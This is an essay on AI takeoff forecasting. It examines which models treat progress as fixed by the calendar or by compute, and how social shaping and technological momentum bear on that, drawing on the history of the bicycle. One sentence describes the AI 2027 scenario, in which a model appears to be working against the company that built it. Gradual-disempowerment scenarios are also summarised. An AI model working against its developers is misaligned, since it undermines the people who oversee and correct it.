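# Is AI progress a given? Testing takeoff models against technological momentum and social shaping

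## What it means to treat AI progress as given

AI forecasters try to estimate when AI systems will reach particular levels of ability and how fast they will move from one level to the next. Much recent work concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. People who study the risks of advanced AI pay close attention to the length of takeoff, because a short one would leave little time to test new systems, fix their faults or pass laws. To model takeoff, a forecaster needs a capability trajectory, which is the path over time of what the best AI systems can do. Some forecasters make that path depend only on the date, while others make it depend on money, chips and research effort, all of which people can supply or withhold.

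Either way, the forecaster needs a unit for capability. A common one is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives AI agents the same tasks, fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time the people needed, and finds where that curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore measures task difficulty, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job, since the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear criteria for success. In May 2026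 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run experiments or serve users. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. For example, if a lab doubles its training compute and its new methods need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute is four times what it was before. The two inputs also interact. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) pointed out that better hardware lets researchers run more experiments, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Brundage also complained that people made confident claims about the pace of AI without stating their theories precisely enough for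 anyone to check them.

### One forecast made twice

Suppose a forecaster in 2025 knows only that the AI time horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) start from this trend in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and add that compute grew exponentially over the same years. With both facts, the forecaster can extend the trend in two ways.

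In the calendar forecast, the date is the only input. With Y for the time horizon, Y₀ for its starting value and t for the months that have passed,

Y = Y₀ × 2^(t/7).

After 28 months, Y has doubled four times, to 16 times its starting value, regardless of what anyone has spent, built or banned.

In the compute forecast, the time horizon grows because compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the speed of algorithmic progress depends on experiments, which use compute. From this they derive that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute keeps growing at its past rate, Y again rises 16-fold in 28 months. If government action, a chip shortage or investor caution halves the growth rate of compute, each doubling takes 14 months and Y rises only fourfold over the same period.

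On the data up to 2025 these are the same line, and no amount of staring at it will separate them. Economists know the problem from the study of production costs. In what they call Moore's law, the cost of a product falls by a steady percentage each year. In Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture, cost falls by a steady percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two on 51 products and technologies. With y for the logarithm of cost and x for the logarithm of cumulative production, and leaving out random noise, the laws are:

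Wright: change in y = ω × (change in x)

Moore: change in y = μ

If production grows at a constant rate r, x increases by r every year, and Moore's law with μ = ωr fits exactly as well as Wright's. Lafond and colleagues call the laws "observationally equivalent" in this case, which is the usual one, since cumulative production in their data mostly followed a fairly smooth exponential. An analyst has a good chance of telling the laws apart only where production growth has changed sharply.

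A curve with the date as its only input is poor evidence that only the date matters. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) states that its own equation, though written as a time trend, captures the effects of science, spillovers from other technologies, larger-scale production and modularity. The date is a good proxy for these factors as long as they keep moving together.

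The two forecasts lead to different policy advice. Lafond and colleagues recommend the calendar for business-as-usual forecasts, because it is simpler and just as accurate. For policy questions they recommend Wright's law, provided that production causes costs to fall. In the case of AI, a minister who believes the calendar forecast should fund safety research now, so that it finishes before the forecast date. On that view, a cap on compute would cost a lot and delay nothing. A minister who believes the compute forecast should see the same cap as a way to gain time.

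A dispute of this kind broke out in November 2026 over research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in that research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, answered that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that counting this extra compute separately brings AI's share below half, which strengthens the case for regulations that restrict research compute. Both sides accept that the acceleration happened but disagree about its cause, and the choice of regulation depends on which is right.

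Including compute in the equation still leaves two problems. Whitfill and colleagues estimated their relationship over years of very fast compute growth, and it might change if a firm under a compute cap moved its best people onto efficiency. This is a version of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in past data can break when policy changes, because people adapt. Causation can also run in the other direction, since better models earn revenue that firms can spend on compute. Some of the correlation would therefore exist even if compute had a smaller effect than the forecast implies. Lafond and colleagues mention the same difficulty with costs (cheaper goods sell more, which raises production) and set it aside to keep their model simple.

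### Exogenous and endogenous

Economists call a variable exogenous if its value is set outside the model, and endogenous if the model's other variables determine it. The capability trajectory is exogenous in the calendar forecast and endogenous in the compute forecast. In the compute forecast, compute itself is exogenous unless the forecaster adds an equation for how revenue and policy determine spending on chips.

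Every model takes some quantities as given and determines others, but a quantity that is given in one model can be determined in another. A textbook model of the goods market takes the interest rate as given and determines national output. A textbook model of the money market takes national income, which equals national output, as given and determines the interest rate. An economist who combines the two models can determine both output and the interest rate.

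Treating something as exogenous is therefore a modelling decision, and the modeller need not believe that it is beyond human control. For example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In the same post they call for a pause, or at least for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capability advances without stopping development. This is consistent with their forecast, which assumes that no such action is taken. A reader who forgets that condition could wrongly conclude that the date will hold whatever anyone does.

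### Given for whom?

A wheat farmer takes the price of wheat as given because sowing less would not noticeably raise it. But the price depends on what all farmers sow and what buyers want, and a government can change it by paying farmers to leave land fallow. Whether the price is exogenous therefore depends on who is asking.

AI companies are in a similar position, though there are far fewer of them and each has more influence than a farmer. If the leading lab stops work and no rival changes pace, the frontier stops advancing until the runner-up catches up, so the leader acting alone can delay progress by roughly the length of its lead. A lab in fifth place has to take the frontier as given, while the leading labs together can largely choose how it moves, at least until newcomers appear. Governments also differ in how much influence they have. One that controls a supply of advanced chips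 can restrict everyone's compute, while one with neither chips nor labs can do little about the frontier except prepare for it.

The labs now write as though they could jointly decide their pace. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company allocates compute, and adds that Anthropic would expect these numbers to change if there were coordination on pacing. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for labs to adopt common limits based on pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training) and other measurements. No lab would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. The proposal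 makes sense only if the pace is endogenous for the labs as a group. It is evidence of what senior people at two companies think they could do together, which is much weaker than evidence that they will do it.

### Four questions inside one word

"The trajectory" can refer to four different things, and people arguing about inevitability often switch between them without saying so. The first is whether a capability ever arrives, such as an AI that can replace a team of researchers. The second is when it arrives, which might be 2027 or 2045. The third is what form the technology takes, for instance whether it reasons in words that people can read, or whether it is one general agent or many narrow tools. The fourth is who controls it, which might be one company, a few governments, or anyone who can download it.

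A prediction that a technology will arrive can be correct without telling us what form it will take or who will control it. The American steamboat, whose story the historian Thomas Hughes (1991) retells in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, is an example. Robert Fulton introduced steamboats on the Hudson, won a monopoly on the Mississippi, and had boats built for it to much the same design, with long, narrow, deep hulls and efficient low-pressure engines. They suited the Mississippi badly, and by 1818 local builders had superseded them with broad, shallow boats whose cruder high-pressure engines were lighter and coped better with sandbars and muddy water. Steam came to both rivers, sooner to the Hudson, but the boats differed, and control of the western trade slipped away from Fulton despite his legal monopoly.

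People argue that delaying AI is pointless because "someone will build it anyway." This is a harmful mistake, because AI's timing can matter even if its arrival is certain. Suppose researchers need six more years to learn how to supervise a very capable system that is three years away. A three-year delay would then change the outcome a great deal, even if the system was always going to arrive. It is just as mistaken to conclude that a technology could have been prevented because a policy delayed it by five years.

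### Determinism, social construction and momentum

Historians and sociologists argued about this long before anyone forecast AI. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that it drives social change, though a person can hold one of these claims without the other. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's line that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", while the steam-mill gives industrial capitalism. Marx's line is about the effect of machines on society, whereas the calendar forecast belongs with the first claim because it assumes that machines develop on their own schedule. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's ideas, gives the traditional argument for joining the two claims, which is that science is the same everywhere, so the technology that follows from it must be the same, and the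 societies that depend on that technology must eventually be the same too. The essay rejects this argument, as most researchers in the field now do.

Their main alternative is social construction, the view that disputes between groups shape a technology. Engineers nearly always have several workable designs, so something other than engineering has to help choose between them. Hughes cites the early bicycle, which sports cyclists, tourists, elderly men and women all wanted for different purposes. Closure occurs when such groups stop disputing what a technology is for and one design becomes standard. Social shaping is the broader term for the influence of groups, institutions and interests on the speed and direction of a technology's development.

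Hughes himself ended up between the camps. He studied large technical systems, such as electricity grids, which include both machines and the firms, laws, skills and users that make them work. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises his view that such systems develop through both social pressures and what the scientific and technical material allows. A young system is shaped by society but increasingly shapes society as it matures. FreedomLab's *Technological momentum* (2018) explains that a new system is fairly flexible but becomes harder to redirect as it gathers capital, people and interests. Hughes called this growing resistance technological momentum.

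Lock-in is closely related to momentum. It is a state in which no single actor is willing to bear the burden of leaving the current technology, even if an alternative is better. *Momentum* gives the American car as an example. People built distant suburbs around it and dismantled public transport, and they can't go back because the dense cities that buses and trolleys once served are gone.

People who use Hughes's idea differ on how much freedom remains in a mature system. The essay argues that large systems have "deterministic features" and that even political authorities struggle to steer them. Hughes was more optimistic. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he says he believes technology is "quite tamable", partly because he had found that small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for years. But those councils were dealing with a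 young industry, where his own theory predicts that resistance works, so they are weaker evidence about a mature one.

### When each view holds

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that much of this quarrel is avoidable. "Technological determinism" had become a term used mainly by critics to dismiss opponents. Dafoe treated it as a family of claims that differ in how much they emphasize technology's autonomy and its power to shape society, and he looked for the conditions under which each holds. The most prominent condition is the scale of analysis, so two different descriptions of the same technology can both be true. A historian who studies one laboratory over a few years sees options, arguments and accidents. Over a century and across all the industrial countries, many of those accidents cancel out and the paths look much alike. Dafoe attributes this similarity to economic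 and military competition, which punishes those who stray too far.

More looks determined when we take a wider view, which seems to conflict with the wheat farmer example, where less was given for larger actors. Both can be true, depending on whether actors coordinate. A wide view takes in many actors who decide separately, and if competition pushes them all the same way, any one actor's preferences hardly matter. If the same actors bind themselves to a common decision, they in effect become one large actor, and the path that was given for each of them is no longer given for the group. So the determinist has a strong case when AI labs race each other, but a weaker one when they make an agreement and keep it.

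## Finding what a takeoff model holds fixed

A calendar forecast is easy to recognise because the date is the only thing in it. Most takeoff models are much bigger. They have feedback loops and dozens of parameters, and a reader can mistake all that movement for a picture of society reacting to AI, when often it is only AI reacting to itself. Four questions help to tell the two apart:

- Which variables depend only on the date? These are usually numbers that the modeller has typed in year by year, such as how much compute a lab will own.
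- Which feedbacks run inside the technology? The standard example is AI that speeds up AI research, which produces better AI.
- Which actors respond to harm, cost or fear? An investor, voter or regulator counts only if something that happens in the model changes what they do.
- Does any feedback slow progress as well as speeding it up?

A takeoff model can include slowdowns that nobody chooses. For example, ideas tend to get harder to find as a field matures, which slows research. A government could also slow research deliberately, by capping training runs after an accident. Most modellers include the growing difficulty of finding ideas but leave out this kind of government intervention.

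A toy equation shows what leaving something out amounts to. Suppose that capability grows each year at the rate

growth = g + aA − bH

where A is capability so far and H is the harm AI has done so far. The constant a measures how much AI helps with research, and b measures how strongly people respond to harm by slowing things down. A calendar forecast keeps g and drops the rest. A modeller who adds automated research brings in aA. A modeller who never mentions harm has in effect set b to zero, which is a strong claim about politics to make by omission.

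### Inputs that follow the calendar

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews several forecasting methods, including a very simple extrapolation of revenue. The leading AI companies were earning something like $20 billion a year in late 2025, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it reaches $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, in about six years. The forecast holds the growth rate fixed, so customers' decisions can't change it, even though revenue depends entirely on those decisions. The forecasters admit that there is "something silly" about the method, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, but they give it some weight.

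In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain. Earlier forecasters such as Hans Moravec had instead estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and asked when computers would match it. Cotra counted algorithmic progress as if it were extra compute, and her forecast is the date when the rising supply of this "effective compute" meets the fixed training requirement. Her median date for AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. In this model, the AI systems that developers build along the way don't bring the date closer, and their effects on the world don't delay it.

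A feedback can also be hidden in a constant. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. It relies on a forecast of time horizons. The horizon starts at 30 minutes, the first doubling takes four months, and each doubling is 15% easier than the last. Full automation of coding requires a horizon of a bit over a year.

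If "15% easier" means 15% less time, the arithmetic is short. Going from half an hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 12 doublings, which together last

4 × (1 − 0.85¹²) / 0.15 ≈ 23 months.

The infinitely many doublings after that would together take less than four more months. One reason given for the 15% is that AI will be doing part of the research. But because the 15% is a constant, the speed-up happens at the same time even if the lab has no chips to run its AI researchers on. The fuller model behind the scenario did treat automation, compute and labour separately, though crudely.

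### AI that speeds up AI research

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model added a feedback loop that Cotra's framework lacked. Davidson split software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute an AI would need to do all of them than to do 20% of them. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the tasks, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster still. With Davidson's settings, the model gave 2040 as the date for AI that can do almost everything people can. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

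The AI Futures Model, which the project released in December 2025, describes the loop in much more detail. Its core is a pair of equations:

E = C × S

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

E is effective compute, C is training compute and S is software efficiency. R is research effort, which depends on coding labour, compute for experiments, and "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Higher E lets AI do more of the coding and choose better experiments, which raises R, then S, then E again.

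The AI Futures Project divides the result into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a lab's coding. In the second, its research taste reaches that of the best human researcher. In the third, it advances from there to superintelligence, at a speed that depends largely on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Eli Lifland's median settings, improvements in taste alone are not quite enough to outpace that difficulty, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster.

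So the model allows for a slowdown, but no actor in it can choose one, because compute and human staff enter as columns of numbers, with one value for each date. In a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead said that nobody had revised these columns since December, although Halstead now expected companies to spend more on data centres. If the model calculated investment itself, nobody would need to update the figures by hand. The update also added a formula that converts AI capability into company revenue, which the forecasters use to estimate when coding will be fully automated. But revenue doesn't fund anything in the model, so a lab could earn ten times as much without getting any more chips.

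The entries in these columns affect the forecast. When the project replaced its *AI 2027* model with the new one, the predicted date for a superhuman coder at median settings moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that early AI systems have less effect on research, and about one came from using slower growth in compute and staff as an input.

In 2026, forecasts shifted back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder (an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers) had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons it gives include results from newer models and a shorter estimate of how long time horizons take to double. The forecasters sensibly responded to evidence about the technology, but none of these revisions made anyone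 inside the model respond to that evidence.

METR published a much smaller version of this model in February 2026. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. Kwa thought that the larger model was too sensitive to guesses about time horizons, one of which could move its date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's equations are

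dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log CS − log E₅₀))

Here L is human labour and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so their labour counts twice as much when AI can do half of all tasks and a hundred times as much when it can do 99%. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labour and compute. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share rises. Kwa assumes that the share never reaches 100%. The median forecast for 99% automation is 2032.

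Kwa's model gives a range for most of the uncertain quantities but only one path each for labour (L) and compute (C). L doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. C grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The 40 simulated futures on the graphs therefore differ in how research works but not in how many chips anyone buys, so their spread doesn't show what a cap on compute would do. Estimating that requires a separate calculation with a different compute path.

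Agreement between models can't test an assumption they share. Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications", and Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of dating the Automated Coder (from time horizons, revenue and the speed-up of engineers) gave almost the same answer. This agreement is some evidence that neither result depends on a quirk of the method. But Kwa chose a compute path that approximates the AI Futures Model's after 2030, and the project's three methods all run inside one model with one set of inputs.

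### Who decides how much to invest

Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, built a model in which somebody does choose how much to invest. *GATE* (2025) links AI development to the world economy. Spending on chips and research raises effective compute, which lets AI take over more of the tasks that people do. Economic output then rises, and part of it pays for more AI. With median settings, GATE projects AI that can do nearly everything in 2034.

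The investor is an imaginary benevolent planner who divides the world's output between consumption and several kinds of investment, and who wants to make the present value of a typical household's consumption as large as possible. This makes investment endogenous. The planner buys fewer chips if they cost more, and also pays a penalty for hurrying. For ordinary capital, adding an amount I to a stock K costs

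I + aI² / (2K),

with a measured in years. If a is one year and the stock is 100, adding 10 costs 10.5 but adding 50 costs 62.5. The modellers also penalise fast growth in compute. So GATE has a decision-maker who responds to cost, and the response slows things down.

But this planner doesn't behave much like the people who run AI companies. No rival can beat it to a product, so it never has a reason to rush or to hold something back. It also counts all the benefits of research, whereas a real firm loses many of them to competitors who copy its ideas. Epoch warns that this could bias the model's path "substantially" upwards, and gives users a setting called the R&D wedge, which makes the planner underrate the returns to research and so spend less on it. Using a planner is defensible because it avoids guessing how the AI market will be organised, but it leaves out most of what people disagree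 about in debates over racing.

Another optional setting in GATE makes the planner uncertain about how far automation will go. By default, the planner knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate any share of tasks. With the uncertainty setting on, the planner also considers that automation might level off, say at 60%, and invests more cautiously until the evidence rules this out. Under either setting, automation eventually reaches 100%, because Epoch was mainly interested in what happens if it does.

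GATE also fixes the direction of progress more firmly than its speed. Economic incentives can change the date at which AI becomes able to do each task, but not the order in which it becomes able to do them. In the earlier section's terms, the model takes much of the form of progress as given.

The planner's goal in GATE doesn't include harm to people. Users can cap large training runs or tax hardware and see how the timeline changes, which is very useful for comparing policies. But GATE has no accidents that could lead to a cap, so the user has to impose it.

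### People who react and change nothing

*AI 2027* looks like the opposite case because its scenario includes many people reacting to AI. Ten thousand protesters march in Washington. By July 2027, 60% of the public disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. Trailing companies lobby for rules that would slow the leader, but the President sides with OpenBrain. China has reason to want an arms control treaty but fails to persuade American diplomats. In August, officials become so frightened that they speed up. They tighten chip export controls and plan to seize rival companies' data centres, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%.

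To date each milestone, the forecasters estimated how long people alone would need to reach it from the previous one, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up research. The calculation doesn't include public opinion. For example, people alone would need about 3.5 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. If the speed-up rises exponentially from 5-fold to 25-fold along the way, it would take about four months.

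*AI 2027* includes political checks on AI development and argues, through its story, that they would fail because the United States and China fear losing to each other. This is a somewhat different fault from leaving politics out, because it gives readers an argument they can dispute. The scenario also has two endings, which depend on how OpenBrain's leadership responds in September 2027, when its safety team wants to shelve a model that seems to be working against the company.

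| Model | What the modeller sets from outside | Feedback inside the technology | Reaction to harm or fear | What slows progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | The whole curve | None | None | Nothing |
| Cotra's biological anchors (2020) | Compute needed, compute available, algorithmic progress | None | None | Nothing that happens in the model |
| Davidson's model (2023) | Effective compute gap between 20% and 100% automation | AI automates software and hardware research | None | Harder ideas |
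| GATE (2025) | Order of automation, eventual full automation, policy | AI raises output, which pays for more AI | None, though the planner responds to costs and to doubts about returns | Harder ideas, cost of fast expansion, cautious investment |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Time people would need, research speed-up at each milestone | AI speeds up research | Plenty in the story, but none that slows the leader much before September 2027 | Harder ideas, limited compute |
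| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Compute and human staff at each date | AI writes code and chooses experiments | None | Harder ideas, limited compute for experiments |
| METR's simpler model (2026) | Compute and human labour at each date | AI does a growing share of research | None | Harder ideas, tasks that still need people |

### Scenarios without brakes

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar complaint about a different kind of forecast. Scenarios of gradual disempowerment describe people losing control of society with no sudden takeover. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's version, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption pile up until society collapses. In the version by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI displaces people from the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve them. Jedlička argues that both contain only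 feedback that makes the risks worse. Hardly anyone in them resists the slide towards catastrophe, which is not how societies have usually behaved.

The charge seems to fit Kasirzadeh's scenario fairly well, since her metaphor is the boiling frog, which doesn't jump out. It fits Kulveit and colleagues less well, even on Jedlička's description of their argument. People slow down changes they dislike by voting, refusing to work and taking part in government. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that no longer needs human labour and a state that no longer needs human participation. Their argument therefore assumes that people have had ways to slow change, and it describes how those ways weaken.

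Jedlička's criticism is stronger for the years when people can still see what is coming and do something about it. Kulveit and colleagues write of "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", which suggests that people will carry on as they are during those years. Jedlička instead expects people to react to the prospect of very advanced AI before it exists, perhaps with serious social conflict, and calls such a break in social life a "social singularity".

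This is plausible, and people have often resisted machines. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that b in the toy equation is zero, but doesn't estimate its size, so we don't know how strong the resistance would be. Even the sign of b is uncertain, since the frightened officials in *AI 2027* sped up AI progress.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

Jedlička also criticises a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI improves itself without limit, because the modellers assume "no external disruptions" apart from scarce resources. The assumption is unrealistic as a prediction, but stating it matters because it makes the model's result conditional. Similarly, an engineer can warn that a bridge will fail within five years unless someone repairs it, without predicting that nobody will.

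Most of the forecasters above could defend themselves this way. They know more about AI research than about what Congress or the Chinese government will do, and a forecast that mixes the two is hard to check. A policymaker considering a slowdown also needs to know what would happen without one. And the forecast may be meant to bring the slowdown about, in which case the forecasters would be glad if the date passed without the predicted event.

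The defence works only if readers can see the condition. The AI Futures Project conceded in its 2026 update that it had not made this clear. Its supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Anyone who compared the forecasters' medians then may have been comparing answers to different questions. The project now forecasts what will happen if progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible".

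Words such as "if", "assuming" and "unless" are the obvious sign of a conditional forecast, but they are often missing from headlines. The title of METR's note gives a date with no condition. Further down, Kwa writes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed." The adjustments that forecasters make by hand are also useful evidence. In December 2025 Lifland moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data, neither of which concerns treaties. If the wording and the adjustments don't show whether a forecast is conditional, another test is to suppose that governments cap training next year and the milestone doesn't arrive on time. The forecast was conditional if the forecaster could then fairly say "I wasn't wrong".

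A reader who wants an unconditional probability has to supply the politics:

P(arrival) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival if slowdown)

In the 2026 update, Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 if progress goes as fast as it technically can. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, and that a slowdown would cut the 60% to 20%. That reader's overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. A reader more hopeful that treaties will slow progress would get a lower number from the same technical forecast.

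Readers who don't check what a model holds fixed can end up arguing in a circle, since a forecast that assumes no cap on compute can't be evidence that a cap would fail. The mistake also damages forecasters' reputations when their warnings do the most good. If a warning leads to a slowdown and the predicted date passes, the forecasters will seem to have raised a false alarm.

The condition "as fast as is technically feasible" can also be unclear, because it can cover human choices as well as engineering limits. Growth in the compute column of the AI Futures Model slows partly because investors may not keep paying for ever larger data centres, and the forecasters have guessed what those investors will do. Their forecast leaves out deliberate slowdowns but includes a fair amount of ordinary financial caution.

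Scenarios need still more care because their authors choose one path out of many. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible given its detail, and that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. Some people also mistook 2027 for the authors' central forecast, an error separate from any question of policy. Scott Alexander, another co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for the intelligence explosion, although his median had already moved to 2028 and other authors had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one.

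### Capability and social impact

Like Jedlička, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject technological determinism, so their objections to these forecasts are easy to confuse. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the step from what AI can do to what happens in the world. In a guide to their essay, AI as Normal Technology, they write that they expect slow change "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly." Someone could therefore accept every equation in this section and still agree with them.

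They divide that step into stages. Developers build a model and then have to turn it into products. People learn to use the products, and after that organisations and laws have to change, which often requires many parties to agree. Each stage has its own speed limit. They report that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models until GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, nearly a year after those models came out. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. They conclude that policymakers should worry less about how fast capability grows and more about how people deploy it.

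The record of forecasts gives them some support. They point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI up to 2026 were very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as Kokotajlo has conceded. *AI 2027* shows a milder version of the same pattern. When the AI Futures Project graded it in 2026, technical progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, but the predicted merging of Chinese AI companies' efforts had apparently not happened, and the largest error was about the level of public attention to AI. These results also help the modellers' case, because they are a good reason to forecast the technology conditionally and leave the politics to others.

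The disagreement is sharpest over AI that never leaves the lab. In a takeoff model, the most important deployment is a company's use of its own AI for research, and most of Narayanan and Kapoor's barriers are weak there. The company needs no outside customers and no change in the law, and its staff are probably the most willing users anywhere. *AI as Normal Technology* gives two answers. The first is that, in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. That judgment looks less certain since an internal survey in April 2026, cited by the AI Futures Project, in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their coding about four times as fast, though they probably overestimated the gain. The second answer doesn't depend on how close such AI is. Many limits on an AI system's power, they argue, lie in what other people and institutions allow it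 to do, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. If they are right, a fast takeoff inside a lab could still be followed by slow change outside it. *AI 2027* would reply that the most dangerous system in its story has never had an outside customer.

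## Reading histories of technologies for closure and momentum

Modellers often leave people's reactions out of forecasts because nobody has good numbers for them. Historians rarely have the numbers either, but they can show how people argued over a machine, settled the argument and lived with the result. An analyst who wants evidence about a growth path should look for what people disputed, which groups took part, what ended the dispute and what then became hard to change. The path could have gone another way if engineers had two workable designs and a racing club or a parliament decided between them, but probably not if nobody could find a second design that worked.

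Rejected alternatives are often hard to see, even for engineers, partly because people tend to call their choices technically necessary, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie warns in *Knowing Machines* (1996). He cites David Noble's history of automated machine tools in the United States. One method recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back. The other, numerical control, ran the tool from instructions that programmers wrote in advance. An engineer who helped develop both explained that the first left the machinist in charge of speed and output, while the second put management in charge. American firms chose numerical control, and someone who knew only that method could take its history for ordinary technical progress.

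### Bicycles

*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) starts the bicycle's story with the high-wheeled Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its rider sat almost directly over a huge front wheel, so a brick in the road could throw him over the handlebars. Athletic young men saw it as a way to show off, but most other people considered it dangerous, and women were not supposed to ride it.

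Pinch and Bijker call this interpretive flexibility. Groups see different things in the same machine, so they find different faults and want different improvements. Makers who catered to the athletes built even higher front wheels, which carried the rider further with each turn of the pedals. Makers who worried about safety lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back or put the small wheel in front.

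Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 failed commercially, though its chain-driven rear wheel makes it look in hindsight like a direct ancestor of the modern bicycle. Some of the rival designs that now look odd did go on sale. According to Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, nineteen years passed before people took low wheels, rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres for granted as the essentials of a bicycle.

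A dispute reaches closure when the groups involved stop seeing a problem, even if nobody has solved it. One of the two ways this happens, according to Pinch and Bijker, is rhetorical closure, in which somebody persuades people that the problem has gone. For example, an advertisement for the Facile, a slightly lower version of the high-wheeled bicycle, promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were still hazards.

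In closure by redefinition, people accept a machine as the answer to a different problem from the one it was meant to solve. Dunlop promoted the air tyre as a cure for vibration, but the public and sporting cyclists accepted it mainly because it was fast. At first, most engineers thought it a monstrosity, the public laughed at its sausage shape, and sporting cyclists on their high-wheelers did not regard vibration as a problem. When somebody fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle, the crowd laughed until the bicycle outpaced every rival. Race organisers soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable head start against low bicycles with air tyres, and before long no serious racer used anything else. In 1890 one man riding on air tyres won every British championship for low-wheeled "safety" bicycles.

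Pinch and Bijker add that this outcome was not natural, since a racetrack is a poor guide to ordinary roads. They are right about the choice of test but not about the result. Cyclists could have ranked bicycles by comfort or price, but once they ranked them by speed, no amount of persuasion would have put the solid tyre ahead.

Racing could still test a design only if people agreed to let it compete. In 1933 Francis Faure rode a recumbent, a bicycle that the rider pedals lying back, and broke the record for distance ridden in an hour. The next year cycling's international governing body barred recumbents from its races, and manufacturers lost their best reason to develop a faster design. By then, changing the bicycle's shape would also have required new tooling, new parts and new habits for millions of riders.

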